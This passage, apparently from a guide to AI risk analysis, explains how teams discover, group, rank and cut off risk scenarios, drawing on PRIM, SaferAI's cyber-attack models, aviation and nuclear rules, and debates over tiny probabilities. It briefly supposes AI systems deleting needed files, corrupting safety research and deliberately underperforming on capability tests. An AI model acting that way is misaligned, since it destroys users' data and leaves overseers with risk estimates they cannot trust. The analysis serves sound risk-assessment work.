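Clustering looks for runs that behave alike. *Scenario discovery* starts from the runs that went wrong and looks for what their inputs had in common. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out an influential version in 2010, using an algorithm called PRIM, the patient rule induction method:

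1. Run a model many times with different inputs, and mark each run as a failure or not.
2. Begin with a "box" that contains every run. A box is simply a range for each input.
3. Try shaving a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the runs, off the top or bottom of each input's range. Keep the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until the box holds only a few runs, then try widening its edges in case a cut went too far.
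5. Choose one box from the whole series, and drop any limit that makes little difference, so that people can understand the description.
6. If many failures lie outside, set aside the runs in the box and search the remainder for another.

The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one bad cut does little damage.

Two measures help with the choice in step 5. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and *density* is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Suppose a company simulates its disk-cleaning agent 1,000 times, and the agent destroys needed files in 100 of them. PRIM finds a box defined by two conditions: the agent can reach most of the company's drives, and the employee reads few of its requests. The box holds 80 runs, of which 60 are failures. (The figures are invented.)

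Coverage = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%

Density = 60 ÷ 80 = 75%

The density is 7.5 times the overall failure rate of 10%, so the two conditions clearly matter. But 40 failures remain among the 920 runs outside the box. A larger box might hold 200 runs and 90 failures, which raises coverage to 90% but lowers density to 45%. Someone who wants a clear explanation of the failures may prefer the small box, but for screening they should lean towards the large one, because anything outside the box may get no further attention.

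Eighty runs in 1,000 does not imply an 8% probability, because analysts usually vary the inputs widely to explore what could happen, regardless of how likely each combination is. Coverage is also a share of only the failures that the model produced, and the model may omit some kinds of failure.

Marking each run as a failure or a success also discards information about how it unfolded. In *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020) cluster the runs by how they develop over time, then look for the inputs common to each cluster. For the disk-cleaning agent, this could separate a mass deletion that takes one minute from a slow loss of files over several months. A weekly check might stop the slow loss but would come too late for the mass deletion.

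### From 560 cyber attacks to nine

SaferAI's researchers had no set of simulated attacks to cluster, so they chose their scenarios by judgement. The 560 combinations that Murray and colleagues counted match five levels of attacker, the sixteen sectors on the US government's list of critical infrastructure, and seven categories of attack (5 × 16 × 7). The team used the historical record and plausibility to prune these. It then used three further criteria, all concerned with what AI might change:

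- **Capability:** which attacks depend most on skills that AI models can supply?
- **Throughput:** which attacks could AI help people carry out much faster or more often?
- **Novelty:** which attacks were impossible before and might now become possible?

The companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, contains the result. The team first merged the sectors into four types of target, according to how attackers could get in, what they would want and what disruption would do. That step alone would cut 560 combinations to 140. It also replaced some of the attack categories with fuller descriptions, since phishing, for example, is only one step in an attack. After several rounds with four cybersecurity experts, nine scenarios remained. The attackers range from OC1, amateurs, to OC5, the most capable states:

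| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages, including fraudulent business email |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and software that steals passwords for resale |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic |
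| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to foreign states | Espionage with malware that changes its form |

Six of the nine scenarios have the same type of target, and none targets transport and emergency services, the fourth type. Readers can see this because the team published its categories as well as the scenarios it chose.

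The criteria also changed a little in use. The companion paper lists historical prevalence, realism, the expected effect of AI and the removal of near-duplicates. Novelty is no longer a separate criterion, although the expected effect of AI includes helping attackers reach better-defended targets. A practical reason for the change is that the method first estimates how many attackers there would be without AI and how often they would try, then how far AI raises those numbers. If amateurs never attack the control systems of uranium plants today, both numbers start at zero and there is nothing to scale up.

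Murray and colleagues argued in December 2025 that favouring familiar attacks may be justified over the following twelve months, because novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk in that time. The argument may hold for another year after December 2026, but someone would have to make it again with newer evidence.

Each SaferAI model estimates the damage from only its own scenario, so the nine scenarios are not representatives in the nuclear sense, where one scenario carries the frequency of its whole group. Murray and colleagues often narrowed a scenario to make the estimates more accurate, and they say that covering much more of the total risk would take many more models. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray and others from SaferAI, held a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. They also found no objective criterion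 for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

The scenarios in each of the table's two pairs differ only in the size of the target, so a stricter team might have removed one as a duplicate. SaferAI kept both to see whether AI would help attackers move up to larger victims. In the ransomware models, AI drew more attackers towards small companies but hardly any more towards large ones. In the infrastructure models, the number of attackers rose more for large facilities, while successful attacks rose more for small ones. These results are tentative, because human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against small companies, and the other estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. Even so, it would be unsafe to let the small company stand for the large one without checking.

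Criminals can use stolen passwords in many ways, but in the password-theft scenario the team modelled only their use in ransomware attacks. The estimate therefore leaves out the other uses, although one of them, data theft and extortion, has its own model. The estimate may also double-count damage already included in the two ransomware models. Kaplan and Garrick's condition that no event should fall into two rows is hard to satisfy even with nine rows.

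### The same scenarios grouped in three ways

The invented scenarios A to E can be sorted by cause, by outcome or by the safeguard that they share:

| | By cause | By outcome | By shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an agent wipes a company's records | An AI system's own actions | Financial loss | Limits on what agents may do |
| B: attackers strike a power grid | Human misuse | Loss of essential services | Refusal of dangerous requests |
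| C: someone helps cause a pandemic | Human misuse | Mass death | Refusal of dangerous requests |
| D: a model corrupts safety research | An AI system's own actions | Unsafe later models | Limits on what agents may do |
| E: several firms' agents crash a market | Interaction between AI systems | Financial loss | Emergency trading halts |

Scenarios A and D share a cause and a safeguard but not an outcome, while A and E share only an outcome. Scenario F, the speculative chain that ends in extinction, has a clear outcome but is too vague to group by cause or safeguard. Developers face the same choice when they group scenarios. Anthropic, for example, sorts the ways its models might commit dangerous sabotage into eight pathways.

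Grouping by safeguard helps identify failures that would happen together. If the limits on agents don't work, A and D both become more likely. Grouping by outcome is more useful to someone planning a response, since a hospital preparing for a pandemic needs much the same beds whatever caused it. But an outcome group can mix scenarios that need entirely different prevention. For example, limiting one agent's access to files would do little to stop a market crash.

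The choice of representative can matter even more than the choice of group. Put A and D together, with their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 a year and harms of $0.1 billion and $1,000 billion. Calculated separately, their *expected harm*, which is probability multiplied by harm, comes to $0.01 billion plus $1 billion, or $1.01 billion a year. Now let one scenario stand for both, with a combined probability of about 0.101:

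- If A is the representative, the expected harm is 0.101 × 0.1, or about $0.01 billion a year.
- If D is the representative, it is 0.101 × 1,000, or about $101 billion a year.

Using A understates the figure a hundredfold and using D overstates it a hundredfold. Following the nuclear rule would mean using D, which would give a cautious result that is almost useless for comparing this group with others. A and D don't belong in the same group for this purpose, no matter how similar their causes are.

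Separate groups may also share a weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Murray and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities, perhaps because the model deliberately performs badly. Every risk estimate based on those tests would then be too low. No choice of representative scenarios would reveal this error, because it would affect all of them.

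One scenario may also stop being representative of its group after the analysis is finished. Attackers, unlike pipes, can change their behaviour in response to a safety study, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that one representative attack is enough to cover even a year. A precaution that takes fairly little work is to roughly analyse a second member of the group, chosen to be as unlike the representative as the group allows. SaferAI's pairs do this for the size of the target. The analysts should repeat the check when the models or the defences change. If the two results differ widely, they have to split the group, which adds to the list of scenarios to analyse.

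## Ranking scenarios by how much harm they would do

Even after grouping, a team usually has more scenarios than it can analyse, so it has to rank them. Most ranking rules take account of harm, but they differ in how much a low probability can lower a scenario's rank.

### Expected harm

One approach is to rank scenarios by expected harm, from largest to smallest, and divide effort among them in proportion to that harm. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international risk management standard ISO 31000 recommends this.

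Murray and colleagues build the figure from three estimates: how often someone sets off a sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm it does if it gets there. For scenario B, attackers might try to bring down a power grid twice a year and succeed one time in 200, causing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is then 2 × 0.005 × 50 = $0.5 billion a year. Here are the results for all six invented scenarios:

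| | Scenario | Probability per year | Harm ($ billion) | Expected harm ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An agent wipes a company's records | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| B | Attackers strike a power grid | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| C | Someone helps cause a pandemic | 0.001 | 5,000 | 5 |
| D | A model corrupts safety research | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| E | Several firms' agents crash a market | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
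| F | A speculative chain ends in extinction | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ (notional) | 100 |

A team that ranks by expected harm would choose F, C and D.

Because the figures can be added together, the team can see how much of the six-scenario total, about $107 billion a year, its three choices cover. Touzet and colleagues recommend spending limited resources on the scenarios that contribute most to the overall risk. But scenario F makes up 94% of the total, and the harm assigned to it is little more than a guess.

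The order is also uncertain. If every probability could be ten times too high or too low, the expected harm of D could be anywhere from $0.1 billion to $10 billion, a range that includes the figures for B, C and E. The team can be fairly confident that C belongs above A, but not that D belongs above B. A tenfold error would not be unusual, given that the ASSURANCE teams' first estimates for a single pipe differed by a factor of 20,000.

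The ranking also depends on how finely the team divides its scenarios. If the team split D into five equally likely variants, one for each area of safety research, each would have an expected harm of $0.2 billion. None of them would rank in the top three, although their combined expected harm would still be $1 billion.

### Severity first, as in aviation

Aircraft engineers start with severity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, requires manufacturers to show that an aircraft's systems are safe when they fail. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular also known as AC 25.1309-1B, describes one accepted way to do so. Engineers go through the functions of the aircraft and ask what would happen if each were lost or went wrong. They then sort the resulting *failure conditions* into five classes according to their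 effects. The class determines how probable a condition may be and how thoroughly the engineers have to analyse it:

| Class | Typical effects | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Usual analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | Check that the failure cannot affect other systems |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ | The same check |
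| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | Service records or a mainly qualitative analysis |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ | Detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | Detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |

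Each step up in severity from minor lowers the probability limit a hundredfold. If each class were also a hundred times as harmful as the one before, conditions at their limits would all have the same expected harm, so the two approaches are more closely related than they first appear.

The limit for catastrophic failure conditions in aircraft, one in a billion flight hours, dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that all such faults together should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The limit therefore depends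 partly on a guess about the number of failure scenarios.

Engineers have to analyse a catastrophic condition in depth even when everyone already thinks it is almost impossible, because the analysis has to establish that the probability is low. They can't confirm this by watching aircraft fly, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to reach a billion hours.

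Engineers often arrive at such small numbers by multiplying larger ones, which is risky because the failures may share a cause. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, each with a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, well within the limit. But if a burst pipe floods both pumps once in ten million hours, the chance of losing both is about a thousand times higher. Engineers have to study the layout closely to find a shared cause like that pipe.

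For similar reasons, the FAA doesn't rely on calculated probabilities alone. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience suggests the condition can occur. Engineers may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable person would agree that it would not happen, but they may not use a probability calculation to make that case. They can also use a lighter analysis for simple, conventional equipment with a good record.

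An AI team could use this idea by ranking its scenarios by harm alone. It would then choose F, C and E. Scenario E would replace D because E would do twice as much harm, even though D is ten times as likely.

This rule is much cruder than the one in aviation. An aircraft manufacturer has to address every catastrophic condition it identifies, and uses severity to decide how much work each one gets. A team that can analyse only three scenarios would be using severity to decide which ones to leave out. The highest aviation class, "catastrophic", also covers both a fault that kills two people and one that kills 300. Scenarios B, C and F could all belong in that class, so the team couldn't use the classes to choose among them.

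Far-fetched extinction scenarios can also crowd out everything else in a strict ranking by harm. Anyone who can describe two more ways for humanity to die out can fill all three places on the list. Aviation engineers can reject far-fetched failures because they understand the physics, but nobody understands advanced AI well enough to do this with the same confidence. Some AI developers and lawmakers set a minimum size of harm, or severity floor, but this only removes the mildest scenarios and does not rank the rest.

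A team can also give probability too much weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that focuses its security work on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring", judged by the strengths and weaknesses of language models. The developer also rates severity, and the reviewers gave its approach to setting priorities 75%, though they asked for more detail on the scores. A team that considered only likelihood would start with scenario A, which has the lowest expected harm of the six.

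### Scores and risk matrices

Many teams have no probabilities or dollar figures to multiply, so they use scores. In the extended version of failure mode and effects analysis, they rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time. They multiply the three ratings to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, then address the faults with the highest numbers first.

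Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, gives an example of two very different faults with the same number:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to life that inspectors nearly always catch | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |
| A barely noticeable fault that they nearly always miss | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 |

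If the deadly fault were slightly rarer, with an occurrence rating of 5, its number would fall to 100 and the barely noticeable fault would outrank it.

The ratings only put faults in order, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Suppose each extra point of severity means ten times the harm, and each extra point of occurrence means ten times the frequency. A team ranking faults by expected harm should then add the two ratings, because multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. A fault rated 10 for severity and 2 for occurrence gets 12, while one rated 6 and 5 gets 11, so the first has ten times the expected harm. Multiplying the ratings gives 20 and 30, which reverses the order.

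In June 2019, AIAG (2019), an American car industry association, announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA. The handbook replaces the risk priority number with *action priority* tables, in which engineers look up the three ratings to find whether a fault's priority is high, medium or low. Severity has the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. The deadly fault now gets a high priority, even with an occurrence rating of 5, and the barely noticeable one gets a low priority. When the priority is high, the team must either make an improvement or write down why the existing precautions are enough.

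According to Quality Digest, the old system already required attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number, so it was somewhat better at catching severe faults than the example suggests. Still, the two methods often give different results. Barsalou applied both to 10,000 simulated sets of ratings, using a risk priority number of 100 as the threshold for action under the old method. Of the 3,199 sets with a high action priority, 249 had a risk priority number below 100. Another 625 sets had a number of at least 100 but only a low action priority.

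The new tables have a serious limitation for rare disasters because they always give a low priority to a fault with an occurrence rating of 1, even if it is deadly and impossible to detect. In a car factory, a 1 may mean that the cause cannot occur, which is a good reason to leave the fault alone. An AI team might give C, D, E and F a 1 only because none of them has happened yet.

A *risk matrix* is simpler still. It has bands of probability along one side, bands of harm along the other, and a priority in each cell. Wisakanto and colleagues also favour broad bands for AI risks, for example one order of magnitude wide, because data on rare events are too sparse to support precise figures. Broad bands are reasonable for recording an estimate, but combining them into a few priorities discards much of the information.

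Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that many organisations had adopted matrices although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. Talbot (2018), a consultant who finds matrices useful for keeping workshops on track, lists some of the faults that Cox identified. One is that they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards. The six scenarios show how this happens:

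| | Harm under $1 billion | $1 billion to $100 billion | Over $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability over 0.05** | Medium: A | High | High |
| **0.005 to 0.05** | Low | Medium: B | High |
| **Under 0.005** | Low | Low | Medium: C, D, E, F |

All six get a medium priority, although the largest expected harm is 10,000 times the smallest.

A matrix can also put scenarios in the wrong order. Suppose the team adds a wave of AI-assisted fraud with a probability of 0.06 and a harm of $2 billion. The matrix gives it high priority, but its expected harm is only $0.12 billion, about a fortieth of C's. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe, as is broadly the case in A to F. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects more examples of illogical rankings, including Cox's example about fuel leaks.

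Average scores can also hide large differences. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The five risks with the highest averages scored almost the same, from 3.44 to 3.49, but the experts' estimates of their chance of catastrophe ranged from 12.8% to 21.5%.

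On such a scale, a risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm (at most $100 million) has an average of 3. A risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm has the same average, yet its expected financial harm is at least 500 times as large. The researchers' figures for the chance of catastrophe are therefore more useful than their averages for finding rare disasters.

The study also shows how much a ranking depends on the precautions that people assume. The experts gave a race between developers a 17% chance of leading to catastrophe with no new AI-specific precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to 7%, below the 12% for environmental harm. A team should therefore decide whether to assume safeguards before it ranks scenarios.

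### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Scenario F ranks first by both expected harm and harm alone, even though its probability is only one in 100 million and its harm is a notional figure.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this problem in 2009 in a short dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with much more money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer and eventually promises to use magic to give Pascal an enormous number of extra happy days. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for the low probability. Pascal always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

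Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, because they have only one life and someone who keeps paying for nearly impossible rewards will almost certainly get nothing. This would protect Pascal, but it requires a cut-off, and it is hard to explain why a probability just above the cut-off should matter when one just below it is ignored.

Hayden Wilkinson defended following expected value in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He accepted that it is uncomfortable to prefer a tiny chance of something vast to a certain, modest good, but argued that refusing to do so causes worse problems. One way to refuse is to put a limit on how much value the world can contain. An extra benefit then counts for less when the world is close to the limit, so a decision today could depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Someone might also have to reject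 the long shot until they learned about Egypt, even though they knew they would choose it whatever they learned.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of valuing tiny chances of enormous benefits has consequences that are hard to accept. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worthwhile, because it gives ten times as many years for a 0.1% cut in the probability. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ that it will work.

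There are three ways to respond:

- **Refuse one of the exchanges.** Beckstead and Thomas call this *timid*. At some point, a slight fall in probability has to outweigh any increase in the reward, however large. Timid theories tend to require extreme caution, and they can make distant, unrelated events matter, as in the Egyptian example.
- **Accept them all.** This is *reckless*, because the person gives up a certain good for almost no chance of a greater one. Reckless theories also value any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite reward.
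- **Prefer each ticket to the one before, but not the last ticket to the first.** This avoids both of the other results, but it gives up *transitivity*, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Without transitivity, a team may be unable to put its scenarios in order at all.

The same problem arises with harm. A team that uses expected value can avoid recklessness only by setting a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit especially implausible, because an additional life of suffering doesn't seem any less bad when there are already many others. The ranking would also depend largely on the limit. If the team capped harm at a thousandth of the figure for F, F's expected harm would fall from $100 billion a year to $0.1 billion, and F would drop from first place to fifth.

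### Choosing what to study

Pascal loses his wallet, but a team that studies F loses only the analysis it could have done instead. It also doesn't have to act on the result. The choice is therefore cheaper than the ones in the philosophers' examples, and the team may not have to settle their dispute to make it:

| Rule | Scenarios to study |
|---|---|
| Follow expected harm without limit, as Wilkinson's argument suggests | F, C, D |
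| Ignore F because its probability is too small, as Monton's might | C, D, B |
| Cap the harm at a thousandth of the figure for F | C, D, B |
| Rank by harm alone | F, C, E |
| Rank by probability alone | A, B and either C or D |

All four rules that take account of harm include C, so the team can start with it. Three of them also include D. The rules differ mostly in which scenario fills the last place.

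Monton's argument is a stronger reason not to act on F than not to look at it. The argument applies to probabilities that really are tiny, and F's probability is a guess. Even 1% confidence in a theory that puts that probability at one in 100,000 would raise the estimate at least tenfold. The team can't know whether to ignore F until someone has given it some thought.

Wilkinson's argument doesn't mean that F needs a full analysis. The size of a possible harm is a reason to study it only if the study might lead to a better decision, and a scenario without definite steps, like F, gives analysts little to examine.

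The team could therefore spend a day on F before deciding whether to give it one of the three places. Aircraft engineers do something similar when they classify every failure condition before analysing the worst ones in detail. The person who proposed F would write down the steps that lead to extinction, and colleagues would look for any that are impossible or easy to prevent. If the steps still seemed possible, the team would have a better estimate to compare with those for D and B. If nobody could describe the steps, the team could study B instead and record the reason. The team should also decide in advance how much time to spend on these initial checks, because people can invent scenarios like F much faster than anyone can check them.

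## Setting a probability below which scenarios are dropped

A team can set a *probability cut-off*, a probability below which it drops a scenario without full analysis. This is quicker than spending a day on a speculative route to extinction such as scenario F. If the cut-off is one in a million per year, the team drops F, at one in 100 million, without having to argue about how much harm extinction would do. Of the other five scenarios, C, D and B then rank highest by expected harm.

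Setting a cut-off involves judgement. Somebody has to choose the number, and whether a scenario falls below it depends partly on how the team has divided its list. Nuclear regulators have had to deal with both problems.

### Cut-offs in nuclear regulation

The simplest rule is the one for the proposed waste store at Yucca Mountain. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), the Department of Energy must leave out any event or process with less than a one in 100 million chance per year. It may also leave out more likely ones if they would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. The wording was the same in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

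The cut-off of 10⁻⁸ per year comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which excluded events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring within 10,000 years (10⁻⁴ ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁻⁸). The cut-off is so low because the period is long. Over a million years, an event just below the cut-off would still have about a 1% chance of happening.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to choose a second number. In two narrower assessments, of groundwater and of people disturbing the store, the EPA wanted to exclude "unlikely" events but had not defined the word. The Federal Register (2002) records the argument that followed. The NRC proposed one in 100,000 per year, which is about a 10% chance over 10,000 years. The EPA preferred one in a million, partly because it lay midway between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, the rate at which it considered an event nearly certain to happen in that time. (The chance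 is in fact about 63%.)

The NRC replied that one in a million was the middle only on a logarithmic scale, and that an event with a 1% chance of happening was not "likely". The EPA also argued that a lower cut-off would allow for the uncertainty in estimates of rare events, but the NRC preferred to address that uncertainty in the estimates themselves. It kept its own cut-off, which was ten times the EPA's, and added that the definition set no precedent for other uses.

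The NRC has a cut-off for accidents near reactors, such as an explosion at a factory or on a passing train. The NRC's *Evaluation of Potential Accidents* (1981), part of a review plan that the NRC revised in 2007, sets it at about 10⁻⁷ per year. A plant's design has to allow for any type of accident that could expose people to radiation above the official guidelines more often than that. Data on such accidents are often poor, so the NRC also accepts a calculated rate of about 10⁻⁶ per year if reasonable qualitative arguments show that the true rate is lower.

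This cut-off applies to the frequency of excessive radiation exposures, not of explosions. An explosion that happens once in 10,000 years could therefore fall below it if fewer than one in 1,000 such explosions would cause a serious release.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, has written a method for new types of reactor, and the NRC has endorsed a revised version as one acceptable approach. NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019) sorts accident sequences into bands by how often they should occur. Each band has a reference dose for someone at the plant's boundary, measured in rem:

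| Band | Frequency per plant-year | Reference dose at the bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated occurrences | 10⁻² or more | 1 rem |
| Design basis events | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | 25 rem |
| Beyond design basis events | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | 750 rem, usually fatal if received quickly |
| Rarer sequences | Under 5 × 10⁻⁷ | None |

The frequency falls 20,000-fold from the bottom of the first band to the bottom of the third, but the dose rises only 750-fold. The reference values therefore set a lower expected harm for rare accidents than for common ones. NEI links the 750 rem figure to the NRC's safety goal for early health effects, and uses all these doses for comparison, not as pass-or-fail limits.

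Analysts put an accident in the last row only if the upper end of their estimate, the 95th percentile, is below 5 × 10⁻⁷. They also calculate the figure per plant rather than per reactor, so a company can't lower it by replacing one large reactor with a dozen small ones.

Analysts use a much lower cut-off inside their calculations, for a practical reason. A plant's fault trees and event trees can produce more combinations of failures than a computer can list. The analysts therefore set a *truncation limit*, and the software discards every combination less frequent than that. To check that the discarded combinations don't matter, they lower the limit tenfold, run the calculation again and see how much the total rises. Here is an invented example:

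| Truncation limit (per year) | Total frequency of core damage (per year) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 30% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 2.80 × 10⁻⁵ | 8% |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.85 × 10⁻⁵ | 2% |

If the analysts have decided to stop when the increase is below 5%, they stop at 10⁻¹². This *convergence check* tests the combined effect of the discarded combinations, which analysts cannot judge from the probability of each one.

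### When a low number is not enough

The IAEA, the international agency that publishes nuclear safety standards, is stricter about the worst accidents. These would release a lot of radioactivity, or release it before people nearby could be protected, and no reasonable measure could contain them once they began. The agency requires designers to achieve the *practical elimination* of such accidents.

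Nuclear plant designers should preferably show that an accident is physically impossible. Their argument has to rest on the laws of nature, so it cannot depend on a pump starting or an operator pressing a button. The IAEA accepts that designers can do this only in very specific cases. Otherwise, they have to show with a high level of confidence that the accident is extremely unlikely.

A calculated probability can support that claim but cannot establish it alone. Designers must also consider whether the safeguards have enough margin and whether one fault could disable several of them. Even if the plant meets its probability target, they must consider whether more protection is practicable. For example, if a large pressurised component could destroy the core by breaking, the safety case depends on high-quality design and manufacture, and on testing and inspection throughout the component's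 life.

If nobody knows how often a flood of a given height will occur, the IAEA recommends adding a safety margin to the design flood level instead of trying to estimate a frequency for each level. This advice is part of its guidance on extreme natural hazards, which draws on the Fukushima accident.

An AI company can sometimes eliminate a scenario in a similar way. If it keeps a copy of its backups on a disconnected drive in a locked room, the disk-cleaning agent cannot delete that copy, whatever errors it makes. Such a guarantee is much harder to give about the model itself. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of probability. They argue for the same combination in AI, but say that current models are too opaque for strong guarantees.

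### May people ignore a small enough risk?

Cut-offs rest on the *de minimis* principle, which holds that people may ignore a risk if it is small enough. Monton's advice to treat tiny probabilities as zero is one version. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) rejects the principle as a rule for rational choice, whether the threshold is set for probability or for expected harm. This criticism applies directly to screening, because the principle removes a risk before anyone analyses it.

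One difficulty is where to put the threshold. Lundgren and Stefánsson begin with three proposals that the philosopher Martin Peterson had examined and rejected:

- **Ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind.** But some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious, and others have no natural version to compare with.
- **Ignore a risk if nobody could establish afterwards whether it had caused harm.** Suppose two substances each add half a percentage point to the chance of death, one starting from almost zero and the other from 10%. The first substance's victims are identifiable, while the second's are lost in the ordinary variation. The added risk is the same.
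- **Ignore a risk below a fixed number.** But any exact number is arbitrary, as with Monton's cut-off.

Peterson settled on a vague limit, with some probabilities clearly above it and others clearly below. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that the limit has to depend on the circumstances, including how many people face the risk. A one in 10,000 chance of death might seem negligible in a village of 100 people, but in a world of eight billion it would mean about 800,000 deaths.

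Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide which group of people to consider. Suppose a new chemical gives each person exposed to it a one in a million chance of dying, and everyone in 1,000 towns of 5,000 people is exposed. Each town faces a 0.5% chance of a death and might reasonably ignore it. But across all five million people, the chance of at least one death is over 99%.

If each town applies the principle separately, together they ignore an almost certain death. A regulator applying it to everyone has to consider all the people exposed, now and in future, and the risks that later decisions will add. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody can do this, and that a cut-off applied this way would no longer save any effort.

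They also object to ignoring small risks completely. Two playground paints might be equally good except that one carries a minute risk of cancer for children with a rare condition. A rule that counts this risk as zero ranks the paints as equal, although the paint without the risk is plainly better. By the same rule, an AI company would see no benefit in a free precaution against scenario F.

Aven and Seif (2022) respond to this criticism from the standpoint of practical risk analysis in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) continue the exchange in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Ignoring small risks only when the evidence about them is good would be sensible, but it wouldn't remove the difficulty with the towns, because they could know the chemical's risk exactly and still divide it among themselves.

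The philosopher Martin Smith suggested basing the threshold on how abnormal an event would be instead of how improbable it is. Lundgren and Stefánsson reject this too in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023). For AI risk, Smith's threshold could be worse than one based on probability, because an unprecedented disaster is abnormal almost by definition and so might be dropped.

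### How splitting hides a pandemic

Dividing a scenario into variants makes each one less probable. Scenario C, in which someone uses AI to help cause a pandemic, has a probability of one in 1,000 per year. Suppose an analyst finds this too vague and divides it by pathogen (20 kinds), attacker (ten kinds) and region (ten), giving 2,000 variants. If they are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.001 ÷ 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or five in ten million.

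Every variant is below the cut-off of one in a million, so the team drops them all. Together they still have a probability of one in 1,000 and an expected harm of $5 billion a year, about three-quarters of the total for scenarios A to E. The team now studies D, B and E, and has dropped the pandemic only because it was split into more detailed variants.

A cut-off based on expected harm has the same weakness. Each variant has an expected harm of $2.5 million a year, less than the $10 million for the agent that wipes a company's records.

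There is no correct size for a scenario that the team could look up. An NRC report on waste stores warns that an applicant and a regulator who use different methods could find it hard to reconcile their lists of scenarios. An applicant who wanted a short list of serious risks would also have a reason to split scenarios finely, so that more of them fell below the cutoff.

### Three engineering replies

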